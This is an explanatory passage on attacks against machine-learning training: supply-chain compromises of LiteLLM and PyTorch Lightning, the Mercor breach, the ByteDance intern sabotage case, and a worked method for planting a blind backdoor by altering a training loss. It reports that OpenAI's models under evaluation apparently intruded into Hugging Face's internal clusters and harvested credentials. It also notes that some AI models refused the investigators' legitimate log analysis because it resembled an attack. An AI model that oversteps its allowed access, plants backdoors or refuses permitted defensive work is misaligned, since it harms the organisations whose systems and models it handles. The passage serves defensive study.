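Ray 2.52.0 added token-based authentication. It came out on 21 November 2025 (piwheels, *ray*), three days after the ShadowRay 2.0 report. Users had to switch authentication on, although Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, had said it would be on unless they opted out.

The login is a single secret token shared by every node and user of a cluster, and Ray rejects requests without it. Ray's documentation warns that the token never expires, that Ray stores it in a plain text file, and that anyone listening on an unencrypted connection can read it. An attacker who steals the token can submit jobs as the ShadowRay attackers did, but would have to find it first, as on the platforms in Hawkins's tests.

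The same release fixed another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which could expose Ray even on a private network. If a developer running Ray on a laptop visited a malicious web page or saw a malicious advertisement in Firefox or Safari, a script in the page could make the browser submit a job to Ray on that laptop. Ray was designed to refuse requests from browsers, but it recognised them by a label that the script could change. The attack also relied on DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat an attacker's site and a private address as the same site.

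According to OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the project's own advisory, the method also worked against Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's private network. An employee's browser delivered the attacker's job from inside the network, so the cluster did not need to be exposed to the internet. The advisory rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one level lower, at "Important", because a user has to visit the page and the rebinding has to work.

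CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its list of known exploited flaws on 17 August 2026, two days before the MLflow flaw, and gave federal agencies three days to act. It did not publish details of the attacks, so there is no public estimate of how many developers or clusters they reached. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, accepted the listing as accurate and advised users to upgrade and turn on the login. The login would stop the attack even if a page got past the browser's defences, because the page's script cannot read the token. Saglam also advised users to look for old copies of Ray in places they rarely check, such as long-lived notebook environments.

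Ray 2.59.0, released on 2 October 2026 according to pepy.tech's *ray*, turns on the login when a script starts a new cluster on its own machine. If nobody has created a token, a cluster started by hand still runs without a login, after a warning. According to the documentation for version 2.61, Ray requires a token on every cluster unless its owner turns the login off.

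## Malicious packages and datasets in the systems that feed training

The ShadowRay attackers submitted their own programs to clusters that anyone could reach. A cluster protected by a login and a private network also runs outsiders' code, because its owners install that code themselves. A training script relies on libraries, which are ready-made code that other people maintain, and most libraries rely on other libraries. The script may also read a dataset from a public site. Someone who can alter one of these libraries or datasets can attack the cluster without having to find it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software, data or a service that the target trusts.

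Python programmers get most of their libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public catalogue of packages. Maintainers typically upload new versions with a token, and anyone else who has the token can upload one too. Users who install a package get the newest version unless they pin it by naming an exact version. Suppose an attacker with the token uploads a malicious version of a library on Monday night. If a data scientist at an insurer installs the library unpinned on Tuesday morning, the machine that trains its fraud detector will run the attacker's code.

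In 2026 attackers tampered with LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning, two packages that AI developers install, and a malicious dataset let an intruder into Hugging Face's internal systems. The incidents varied widely in how close they came to training.

### LiteLLM and the scanner that exposed its token

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets programs use many companies' AI services. It does not train models, but developers install it about 15 to 20 million times a week.

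LiteLLM's automated release pipeline ran Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, name three weaknesses in their pipeline. It did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it fetched the altered one. All its steps shared one environment. That environment held permanent publishing credentials for LiteLLM that Trivy could read but did not need.

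On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and they added 1.82.8 soon after. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Both versions contained a program that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables and sent them to the attackers' server. In 1.82.7 it ran when someone loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, whereas in 1.82.8, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports, it ran every time Python started. A data scientist with 1.82.8 installed could therefore have had credentials stolen by starting a training script in the same environment, even if the script did not use LiteLLM.

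LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more plausible. Its staff received the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, more than half an hour after the packages would have been removed by LiteLLM's account. The download count also fits the longer period. At the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute, all LiteLLM versions combined would have about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, yet the malicious versions alone had over 119,000. That is about 46% of the usual traffic over 152 minutes, so nearly half of all installations were presumably taking the newest version without pinning one.

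Not every one of those downloads was a separate victim, since one company's automated systems may install a package many times a day. Still, LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed an affected version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. Many users had no reason to think they were at risk, because other packages had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. People who ran the official container image were not affected, because it pinned its package versions.

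The attack compromised the integrity of the LiteLLM package and the confidentiality of credentials belonging to people who installed it. Nothing in the published descriptions of the malware concerns models or training data. Whether the attack threatened training depended on who had installed LiteLLM and what their credentials gave access to.

### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. It works for several competing companies at once, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. Its work belongs to the design phase of the five-phase scheme.

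Mercor confirmed fairly little. Fortune's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, and said that it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* carries the same statement. Thousands of companies may well have installed the malicious versions, but SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) described Mercor as the first to publicly acknowledge that it was a victim.

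Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, said it had taken as much as four terabytes of data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the gang, and Nolan found it unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Researchers at Wiz believed that Lapsus$ had recently begun working with TeamPCP, the group widely blamed for the LiteLLM attack. The malware probably collected a Mercor credential that someone later used to copy the data, but no published evidence shows each step.

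The Next Web treats the four terabytes as something Mercor found, although the breakdown it gives comes from court filings and the hackers. It also dates the LiteLLM releases to 27 March, three days after the actual date. The breakdown lists 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. These add up to roughly 4.15 terabytes, which accounts for the full total without a separate collection of customers' training datasets. Such data could be inside the database or stored with the code, but the gang's own inventory does not support reports that customers' datasets were stolen. Nolan described those reports as unconfirmed.

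Meta nevertheless paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. The Next Web and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) both credit Wired for this news, so they count as one source. Meta had made no public statement by 4 April. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not stopped its projects with Mercor.

Meta apparently worried more about its training methods than about the contractors' personal data. A company that orders training data has to explain which subjects to cover, how to choose examples and how to judge an answer. A competitor with those instructions could work out what the company is trying to improve and how. Unlike stolen weights, which would give the competitor a finished model, the instructions could help it build its own. A method is harder to copy than a dataset, as The Next Web argues, if the competitor has to infer it from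 the outside, but written instructions remove much of that difficulty. They are only part of what it takes to train a good model, however, and they go out of date.

Mercor lost confidentiality, and its AI customers and contractors may have too. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that Mercor's poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. Meta also lost some availability, because the data it had ordered stopped arriving when it paused. Nobody has reported that the intruders altered any training data, but an intruder with write access to Mercor's files could have altered training data for several AI companies at once.

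Stolen documents, like stolen weights, cannot be taken back. But Mercor's customers can change the methods the documents describe if they can find out which documents were stolen. The AI companies' investigations are presumably meant to find that out.

### PyTorch Lightning, a compromised training framework

PyTorch Lightning is a training tool built on PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks. It handles repetitive work such as feeding in examples, saving checkpoints and dividing a job among several processors. If the insurer's neural network used it, the training script would begin by importing the package, which is named "lightning" on PyPI. Hopper (2026) writes that this import is at the top of millions of training scripts. Importing a package runs its set-up code before any training begins.

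On 30 April 2026 someone uploaded version 2.6.2 of PyTorch Lightning with a credential stealer in its set-up code, then uploaded 2.6.3 13 minutes later, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. The stealer ran in the background and suppressed its own messages, so a training run could have carried on as usual. Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, written for the security company Safety, compares the two versions and finds that the attacker removed debugging messages from the second, which looks like a person improving the attack by hand.

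The stealer looked for GitHub tokens, package-publishing tokens and credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It also had code to query the clouds' secrets managers. Moving passwords into a secrets manager, as Hawkins advises, would not necessarily have protected them, because a malicious library runs with the permissions of the script that imports it. Sonatype reports that the malware was designed to use stolen tokens to publish infected versions of packages its victims maintained.

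Costa found strong signs that the attacker had bypassed the normal release process. That process publishes three related packages within seconds of one another, but only one had the new versions. GitHub had no matching release, and the files came from a computer with a different version of Python. The attacker therefore probably held a valid publishing credential, but it is not known how they got it. The maintainers' advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) reproduces, still listed the cause as under investigation on 12 May.

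The attacker may also have controlled the project's GitHub page. When a security researcher posted a warning there, an account called pl-ghost, which apparently belongs to the project, closed it within about a minute and replied with a mocking picture. Maintainers who discover a stolen publishing token would normally warn users on that page.

#### How long the versions were available

Published figures range from 42 minutes to 18 hours. The maintainers' advisory should settle the matter but gives no duration. The shorter figure comes from Reinhardt, whose article is a secondary account. It is easier to reconcile with the other evidence:

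- The security firm Socket flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload, according to Hopper, who wrote on 30 April that PyPI had already quarantined the project.
- Costa writes that PyPI acted "within hours", an odd way to describe most of a day.

An 18-hour exposure that ended on 30 April would have begun before 6 a.m. that day. The 18-hour figure may have started as a misreading of Socket's 18 minutes, though that is a guess. The best estimate of the exposure is about an hour, which the maintainers have not confirmed.

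The difference matters for how many people were at risk. If a package has $r$ downloads a minute, the malicious version is available for $t$ minutes and a share $u$ of users take the newest version, the number of malicious downloads is roughly

$$N = r \times t \times u.$$

Snyk, another security company, reports about 311,000 downloads of Lightning a day, or 216 a minute. If 40% to 50% of users took the newest version, as with LiteLLM, there would be 3,600 to 4,500 malicious downloads in 42 minutes and 93,000 to 117,000 in 18 hours. Users may pin a training framework more often than they pin LiteLLM, in which case both estimates are too high.

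The version a team installed matters more than when they installed it. PyPI's quarantine stopped new installations but left existing copies in place, and those would run the stealer again the next time a script imported the package.

Even the affected versions could be hard to identify. GitLab lists versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 under "pytorch-lightning", an older package that people can still install separately. According to Costa, nobody published those versions under that name, and the malicious files were in "lightning". A company that checked its software against this entry alone could have missed an installed copy of the stealer.

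#### How close it came to the models

The malicious code could run inside the training program with the same permissions as the training script, so it could have read the training data, changed the weights in memory or altered a checkpoint. None of the published analyses describes it doing so. Costa found the attacker's changes in four files and judged the other 28 modified files to be ordinary development work, so the part of Lightning that does the training was probably untouched. The stealer was an obfuscated 11-megabyte program, and Costa analyzed only its outer layer.

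The attack is therefore known to have compromised the package and exposed its users' credentials. The advisory tells users to replace all exposed credentials, rebuild affected machines and return to version 2.6.1, but does not mention retraining. A careful team would at least check which of its models came from a machine with the malicious version, because anyone who stole a model registry credential could have altered a model there later.

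Provenance records would have made the malicious versions of Lightning easier to spot if the genuine versions had also had them. The genuine versions had none, so a user who found no record on the malicious 2.6.3 would have seen no difference from the genuine 2.6.1. Torchmetrics, a package from the same company, does publish a provenance record, which ties its file to a particular version of the source code. It also uses publishing credentials that expire quickly, so a stolen one would soon stop working.

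### A dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

A dataset on Hugging Face can include instructions for loading it, such as a settings file that gives the location of each part of the data and explains how to combine them. Hugging Face's servers read these settings when they process uploaded datasets. Anyone can upload a dataset, an ability that the Intel researchers call "contribute", and in July 2026 an intruder used it to take control of those servers.

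Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A malicious dataset had run code on a processing worker, one of the machines that handle uploads. The intruder then gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models, which it had been evaluating, were responsible.

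Hugging Face published a more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, dates the recovered activity from 9 to 13 July and refines the description of how the intruder got in. The earlier disclosure had described two ways to run code, but one of them only read files. The dataset's settings pointed to files on the worker's own disk, and the worker returned their contents as if they were data, including its source code and its environment variables, which contained passwords and tokens. The other method did run code, because the software treated text in the settings as a program.

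Hugging Face had restricted which outside addresses a dataset could name, but the restriction did not cover paths on the worker itself, according to the technology firm noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Data can also harm a model through what the model learns from it, but this intrusion did not require anyone to train a model, and every row of the dataset could have been harmless.

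#### From one worker to the internal network

Ordinary credential mistakes then caused much of the damage. *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by Delinea, which sells credential management, describes a database password with no expiry date, stored in an environment variable. The intruder logged in to the database that supports dataset processing within six minutes of taking control of a server.

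A worse mistake was accidentally giving full administrative rights to an account that several clusters shared, so one stolen credential gave access to all of them. The intruder also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, and could use it to make valid ones. Replacing the stolen tokens would not have been enough, since the intruder could make more.

noze reports 7,677 recorded actions by the intruder on 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. Several security tools raised alarms, but nothing combined them into one urgent alert during the intrusion. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the intruder had disguised the traffic, so investigators had to reverse the disguise to learn which credentials to replace. The AI models they tried first refused much of this work because it too closely resembled an attack, so they ran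 an open-weight model on their own machines.

#### What Hugging Face checked

The intruder read five datasets that appear to contain solutions to security tests, along with records of searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face reports that the intruder did not access other customers' datasets or models. The known harm was therefore the exposure of confidential information, mostly the company's own credentials.

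Whether the intruder altered anything matters more, because many developers start from models and datasets downloaded from Hugging Face. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software matched the expected digests, short codes that change if a file changes. The intruder had gained permission to write to the company's source code and proposed a change to test the automated build system, but a review found no unauthorised changes to the code.

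This evidence is better than what exists for the ShadowRay clusters, whose owners mostly published nothing. Hugging Face recovered some of the intruder's own logs and could match them with its records, including a complete audit log for the database. The account is still the victim's own, and noze notes that no independent analysis had appeared. The finding may also reflect this intruder's aims, since Hugging Face believes it wanted only the test solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that every destructive command the intruder sent to the cloud service was a dry run that changed nothing. A criminal with the same access could have deleted data or replaced models.

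The worker was processing datasets, not training a model, so this incident was further from training than the Lightning incident. A training machine that loads an outsider's dataset with similar software faces the same risk, and it may well have access to the company's registry.

### Why a short exposure can give long access

In each of these attacks, outside code ran somewhere that also held powerful credentials. Attackers altered something people trusted and gained credentials they could use to alter the next trusted thing.

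| What carried the malicious code | Credentials within reach | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March | LiteLLM's publishing credentials | Two malicious LiteLLM releases |
| LiteLLM, 24 March | Those of everyone who installed it, Mercor apparently among them | Lapsus$ claimed Mercor's data |
| PyTorch Lightning, 30 April | GitHub, cloud and package-publishing credentials | The malware was built to infect more packages; the extent is unknown |
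| A Hugging Face dataset, July | Cloud and cluster credentials, a token-signing key | Five datasets read; write access to source code, with no changes found |

This attack linked integrity and confidentiality, which security practice treats separately. The compromise of Trivy exposed LiteLLM's token, which let attackers compromise LiteLLM and then the people who installed it. A team whose models are intact after such an attack still has to deal with it, because someone may hold a credential that can change those models.

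How long the attacker's access lasts has little to do with how long the malicious package was available. Let $E$ be the time from the theft until a credential expires, and $R$ the time until its owner cancels it. The credential is useful for

$$A = \min(E, R).$$

A permanent token never expires, so $A = R$ and the only limit is how quickly the owner notices. Suppose a company installed Lightning during the 42 minutes and learned of the problem on 7 May, when the entry in GitLab's database first appeared. Its permanent credentials would have been useful to the attackers for seven days, 240 times as long as the package was available. A one-hour credential would have been useful only until it expired, unless the malware was still installed and took the replacement. $A$ understates the problem if an attacker uses the time to create new credentials, as the intruder at Hugging Face could with the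 signing key.

None of this is specific to machine learning. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the same point about the Hugging Face break-in, where the attacker relied mostly on exposed credentials after getting in. Costa lists seven linked attacks between 19 March and 30 April, whose targets include a password manager's command-line tool and software from SAP. Analysts disagree about whether one group was behind them all. The thieves took credentials wherever they could find them, and training machines held many.

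The incidents therefore only partly support Hawkins's ranking. LiteLLM's token leaked from a software build pipeline, Mercor produces data before training starts, and Hugging Face's worker was processing uploads. Only the Lightning code was likely to run inside training programs, and that case has the least public information about victims. But attackers who enter at any of these points may find credentials for the training environment, which would let them change the models.

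Waiting before installing new releases is an effective defence against malicious packages. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version released less than, say, three days ago. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both LiteLLM versions and both Lightning versions, even if the 18-hour figure were right. The delay applies to urgent security fixes too, so someone has to watch for those and let them through. PyPI also recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and digest of every package, so that a training machine installs the same files each time.

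Neither measure would have stopped the dataset at Hugging Face, because its code did not come from a package. The useful precautions against such a dataset are to process untrusted data on machines that hold no valuable credentials and cannot reach the rest of the company's systems. Hugging Face has since closed the paths that the dataset used and rebuilt the affected servers. It also cut off its processing programs' access to the cloud service that issues credentials to servers.

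## Tampered training code: the ByteDance case and the blind-backdoor experiments

Cooldowns and lock files can keep outside code off a training machine, but they don't stop a colleague who has permission to log in and change what runs there. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with its model training, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Tian has since admitted to part of what the company alleged, and former colleagues accuse him of much more.

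### What ByteDance alleged and what it denied

According to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, the case became public on 18 October 2024 through messages in several WeChat groups. The messages alleged that hacked code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and that the losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars. The next day, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training but called those figures exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). It also said the incident had not affected its online operations or commercial projects.

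Some coverage was less careful. The headline on Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024), published two days after the denial, presented $10 million in damages as fact. Lv's fact check, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, understated the harm by reporting that even the project itself had suffered none.

ByteDance contradicted that in an internal memo of 5 November. According to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, the company told staff that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that he had significantly disrupted one research project's training. According to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, ByteDance also reported him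 to his university and to two industry bodies concerned with professional ethics.

ByteDance sued the intern later that month in a Beijing district court. Besides the 8 million yuan, it asked for 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, called it unusual for a company to sue an intern for so much. According to TechNode, legal experts thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power.

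The rental price that Lumelsky and Elbaz used for ShadowRay, $3 to $4 an hour for an A100 processor, allows a rough check. At that price, ByteDance's figure of $1.1 million would cover about 275,000 to 367,000 processor-hours, or 11 to 15 days on a cluster of 1,000. For the rumoured 8,000 processors to waste even $10 million, all of them would have had to produce nothing useful for 13 to 17 days. That could have happened within two months, but nobody has published evidence for it. A loss of $1.1 million would have taken far less disruption, and part of it may be staff time.

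### The accounts given in 2026

Tian gave his version of events in a podcast released on 12 October 2026, shortly after news that his start-up had raised nearly $30 million. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), summarizes his account. He said he had a GPT model write a program that stalled or stopped another intern's jobs, and that he ran it manually about five times in about ten days. He said the other intern had been taking up other people's computing power and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with complaints. Tian called his own conduct wrong but denied that he had been short of processors.

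IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which summarizes a Bloomberg interview from the same month, reports that he said he stopped the program to free computing power for other researchers. His explanation is close to ByteDance's, since both concern who got to use the machines. He and the company disagree most about the scale.

After the podcast, people who had worked on the affected projects circulated a much graver account. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports their claim that the sabotage ran from March to the end of July 2024. They say it began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project led by interns that used no more than 100 processors, and moved to Goku, a video-generation project to which ByteDance was giving more and more of its machines. Goku's runs at first stopped every day or two, and later could hardly last two or three hours. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching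 them around the clock.

| Account | Period | What suffered | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, October and November 2024 | June and July 2024 | One research project | Discontent over the team's resources |
| Tian, October 2026 | About ten days, some five times | One other intern's experiments | To stop that intern from crowding out colleagues |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | March to July 2024 | LlamaGen and Goku | Tian's own project lacked computing power |

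Each party has a reason to be biased. Tian is raising money for a company, and the colleagues lost months of work. ByteDance had reason to play the matter down in public and to stress the damage in court. It also had the best records, and its figure of two months falls between the other two.

凤凰网科技 identified three people who vouched for the colleagues' account and found from their GitHub profiles that they had been interns at ByteDance. Two were joint first authors of the Goku research. This is evidence of who they are and that they were in a position to know, but it does not verify their allegations. An earlier unsigned open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, also alleged five months of sabotage against at least two projects. It urged NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to reconsider a prize it had given to a paper by Tian. The letter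 probably came from some of the same people, so it adds little independent support.

In 2024, Chen relayed a Chinese newspaper's report, based on an unnamed source inside the company, that Tian had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing during the investigation. Tian now says he never denied what he did and objected only to exaggerations of it.

The text of the court's judgment is not public, but the court reportedly ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claims for 8 million yuan and an apology. Tian confirmed the sum on the podcast and said he accepted it. Reports differ on whether he must also give up his three years of intern pay. He describes the 500,000 yuan as that pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, while IT之家 lists the lost wages separately. ByteDance has appealed, and 字母榜 described the appeal as still pending on 16 October 2026.

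The court awarded ByteDance a sixteenth of what it asked for. Without the text of the judgment, one cannot tell whether the court doubted the damage, found the loss poorly documented, or thought an intern's contract limited what he could owe. No court has ruled on the colleagues' wider allegations.

### Why sabotage looks like an ordinary fault

If the colleagues are even roughly right, skilled engineers looked for the cause of these failures for months while one of their own team was producing them. That is less strange than it sounds. A large training run uses many machines at once, and one failing machine can stop all of them. If each of $n$ machines has a chance $p$ of failing on a given day, the chance that the run breaks off that day is

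$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Suppose a run uses 128 machines, each with a 1-in-200 chance of failing on any given day. The chance that at least one fails that day is $P = 1 - 0.995^{128}$, or about 47%, so the run would stop roughly every other day even without sabotage. On these assumptions, Goku's early interruptions would have looked normal. Failures every two or three hours would have been abnormal, since each machine would have had to fail about once every 10 to 16 days. But by the time failures were that frequent, the team had spent weeks treating the interruptions as routine.

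Crashes are easy to notice, but a run can also continue while its error suddenly jumps, or finish with a model that is slightly worse than it should be. The cause might be a faulty chip, bad data, poorly chosen settings or a mistake in the code, and according to 凤凰网科技, testing each possibility takes another experiment and another wait for the result. Intermittent faults are harder to diagnose, because a run that works after a change does not prove that the change fixed it. The colleagues say that in March 2024 one such problem disappeared after a LlamaGen researcher downloaded a fresh copy of a model that the project used, and nobody found out why.

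Comparing two training runs is of limited help in finding a fault, because chance affects training at many points, such as the order in which the program reads the examples. Engineers therefore fix the starting point of the random number generator to make a run repeatable. The open letter alleges that Tian interfered with this repeatability, which would take away the engineers' main way of isolating a fault.

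Many people can legitimately change the code on a shared cluster, and a code repository records edits to the team's own files but not to the libraries those files use. The open letter alleges that Tian altered one of these libraries, PyTorch, inside containers that the repository did not track, so a reviewer who read every change in the repository would not have seen the alteration.

According to his colleagues, the discovery on 30 July 2024 was partly luck. Someone working on a failed job noticed odd code in the copy of PyTorch on one machine. The machine's login records listed only its owner and Tian. When the team's leader asked Tian about it, he said he had wanted to study the code, and the matter rested until the next day, when another colleague found suspicious files in his personal folder. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

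The colleagues also say that Tian was in the debugging group throughout and attended its meetings, so he knew what they suspected. This allegation most separates an insider from the attackers described so far. Hawkins's testers and the ShadowRay gangs had to find a way in and work out for themselves what the defenders knew. An insider has a valid account and a plausible reason to be on any given machine, and can take part in the investigation.

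Tampering with training threatens both availability and integrity. Stopping a job wastes computing time. Changing its underlying code or starting weights may also spoil the results of runs that finished, so the team has to decide how far back to distrust its experiments. Restoring the software is easy once the team has identified a clean copy.

### How a second term in the loss teaches a backdoor

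Sabotage that makes training worse eventually prompts an investigation. Altering the code so that the model trains well but also learns an extra behavior would give nobody a reason to investigate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* how to do this by changing only the loss computation in a training program.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. For a model that gives probabilities, the usual choice is

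$$\ell = -\ln(\text{probability the model gave to the right answer}).$$

The loss is 0.05 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, and 3.0 when it gives it 5%. At each step, the training program calculates the direction in which to change each weight slightly to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. This list of directions is called the gradient. Apart from the data, only the loss determines what the program trains the model to do.

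In the attack, the program computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$ as before. It also makes copies of the examples, adds the trigger to them, gives them the labels the attacker wants and computes a second loss, $\ell_{m^*}$. It then trains on the weighted sum

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}.$$

A toy fraud detector makes the effect visible. It has two inputs. The first, $x$, is 1 for a claim with suspicious features and −1 for a claim without them. The second, $t$, is 1 if the claim contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and computes

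$$s = a x + b t, \qquad P(\text{fraud}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose ordinary training has reached $a = 3$ and left $b$ at 0. A fraudulent claim without the trigger has $s = 3$, and the model gives it a 95.3% chance of being fraud. The hidden code now makes a copy of the claim with $t = 1$ and the label "honest". The model is just as sure that the copy is fraud, so the second loss is high. With $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ both at one half, the sums are:

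| Weights | Ordinary loss | Hidden loss | Total | Chance of fraud, no trigger | Chance of fraud, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 3,\ b = 0$ | 0.049 | 3.049 | 1.549 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| $a = 3,\ b = -8$ | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 95.3% | 0.7% |

The ordinary loss is identical in the two rows because no claim in the insurer's data contains the trigger, so $b$ never affects the score. Honest training therefore doesn't push $b$ toward any particular value. Minimizing the hidden term lowers $b$ until the trigger outweighs everything suspicious about a claim. A tester who ran the usual claims through both models would get the same score on every one.

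In real models, the two aims compete for the same weights. Even in the toy model, the hidden term also pushes $a$ down at first, which would make the detector worse, while the ordinary term pushes it back up. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, accuracy drops and somebody notices. An attacker who ran the training could try several values, but one who only inserted code could not.

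Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this with a known method for training a model on several tasks at once, which sets the coefficients during training. If $g_m$ and $g_{m^*}$ are the gradients of the ordinary and hidden losses, the method chooses non-negative $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient $\alpha_0 g_m + \alpha_1 g_{m^*}$ as short as possible. For example, if $g_m = (1, 0)$ and $g_{m^*} = (0, 3)$, the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined gradient is $(0.9, 0.3)$. A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate. With equal coefficients, the hidden loss would fall nine times as fast as the ordinary one, and the hidden task would dominate.

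### What the attacker needs, and what the experiments found

The attack is "blind" because the attacker does not see the training data, the training run or the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that the attacker changes only the loss code and knows the model's task, its likely designs and the general kind of data. An insurer that trains on claims it collects itself and keeps others from altering them is therefore well protected against a backdoor planted through data alone, but not against this attack.

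Much of the code in a training program comes from people its owner has never met, and the checks on that code can be weak. "Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" reports that the tests in three of the most popular PyTorch code collections of the time checked only the shape of the loss (how its numbers are arranged), not whether its value was correct. Checking the value is hard because results on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run.

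Later events make the assumption about access more credible. Hawkins's testers got altered code into a training environment through a repository. The malicious PyTorch Lightning releases of April 2026 could run inside the training programs that imported them, which is the access the attack requires, although they did not carry out the attack.

The experiments covered several kinds of model. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs, the hidden task was to label any picture containing the trigger as a hen. The trigger was a pattern of nine pixels in one version, a single pixel in another, and in a third a toy that a person could place in front of the camera. The researchers tested the toy with photographs they took in a zoo.

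| Ordinary task | Hidden task | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Hidden-task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize objects, trained from scratch | Pixel pattern means "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognize objects, further training of an existing model | Single pixel means "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| The same | Toy in the picture means "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
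| Read a two-digit number | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Count the faces in a photo | Identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | Reviews naming Ed Wood are positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

The largest loss of ordinary accuracy is 0.4 points. Two training runs of the same honest program can easily differ by more than that, so a team could not identify a tampered model from its score. The number reader's ordinary accuracy improved slightly. The automatic coefficients were also tested on this model, and gave 96.0% ordinary accuracy against 94.5% with fixed ones, a gain of about 1.6 points, although the authors describe it as at least 3%.

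The film-review model is the most worrying of these for anyone who runs a service, because the attacker never has to send it any input. Its trigger is the name of a director famous for bad films, so any member of the public who mentions him sets it off. "Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" suggests that the same method could work on software that screens job applications or filters abusive comments. For the fraud detector, an equivalent trigger might be the name of a particular repair garage, which would cover every customer who used that garage.

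The face-counting model normally outputs the number of people in a photo, from one to "five or more". With one pixel switched off, it identified people instead, using the same five outputs for four chosen people and "none of them". Someone who could see only a public attendance display could then learn who was in the room. The model's 62% accuracy in identifying people was modest, and the attack required photos of the four people labeled with their identities, or a second model to supply the labels.

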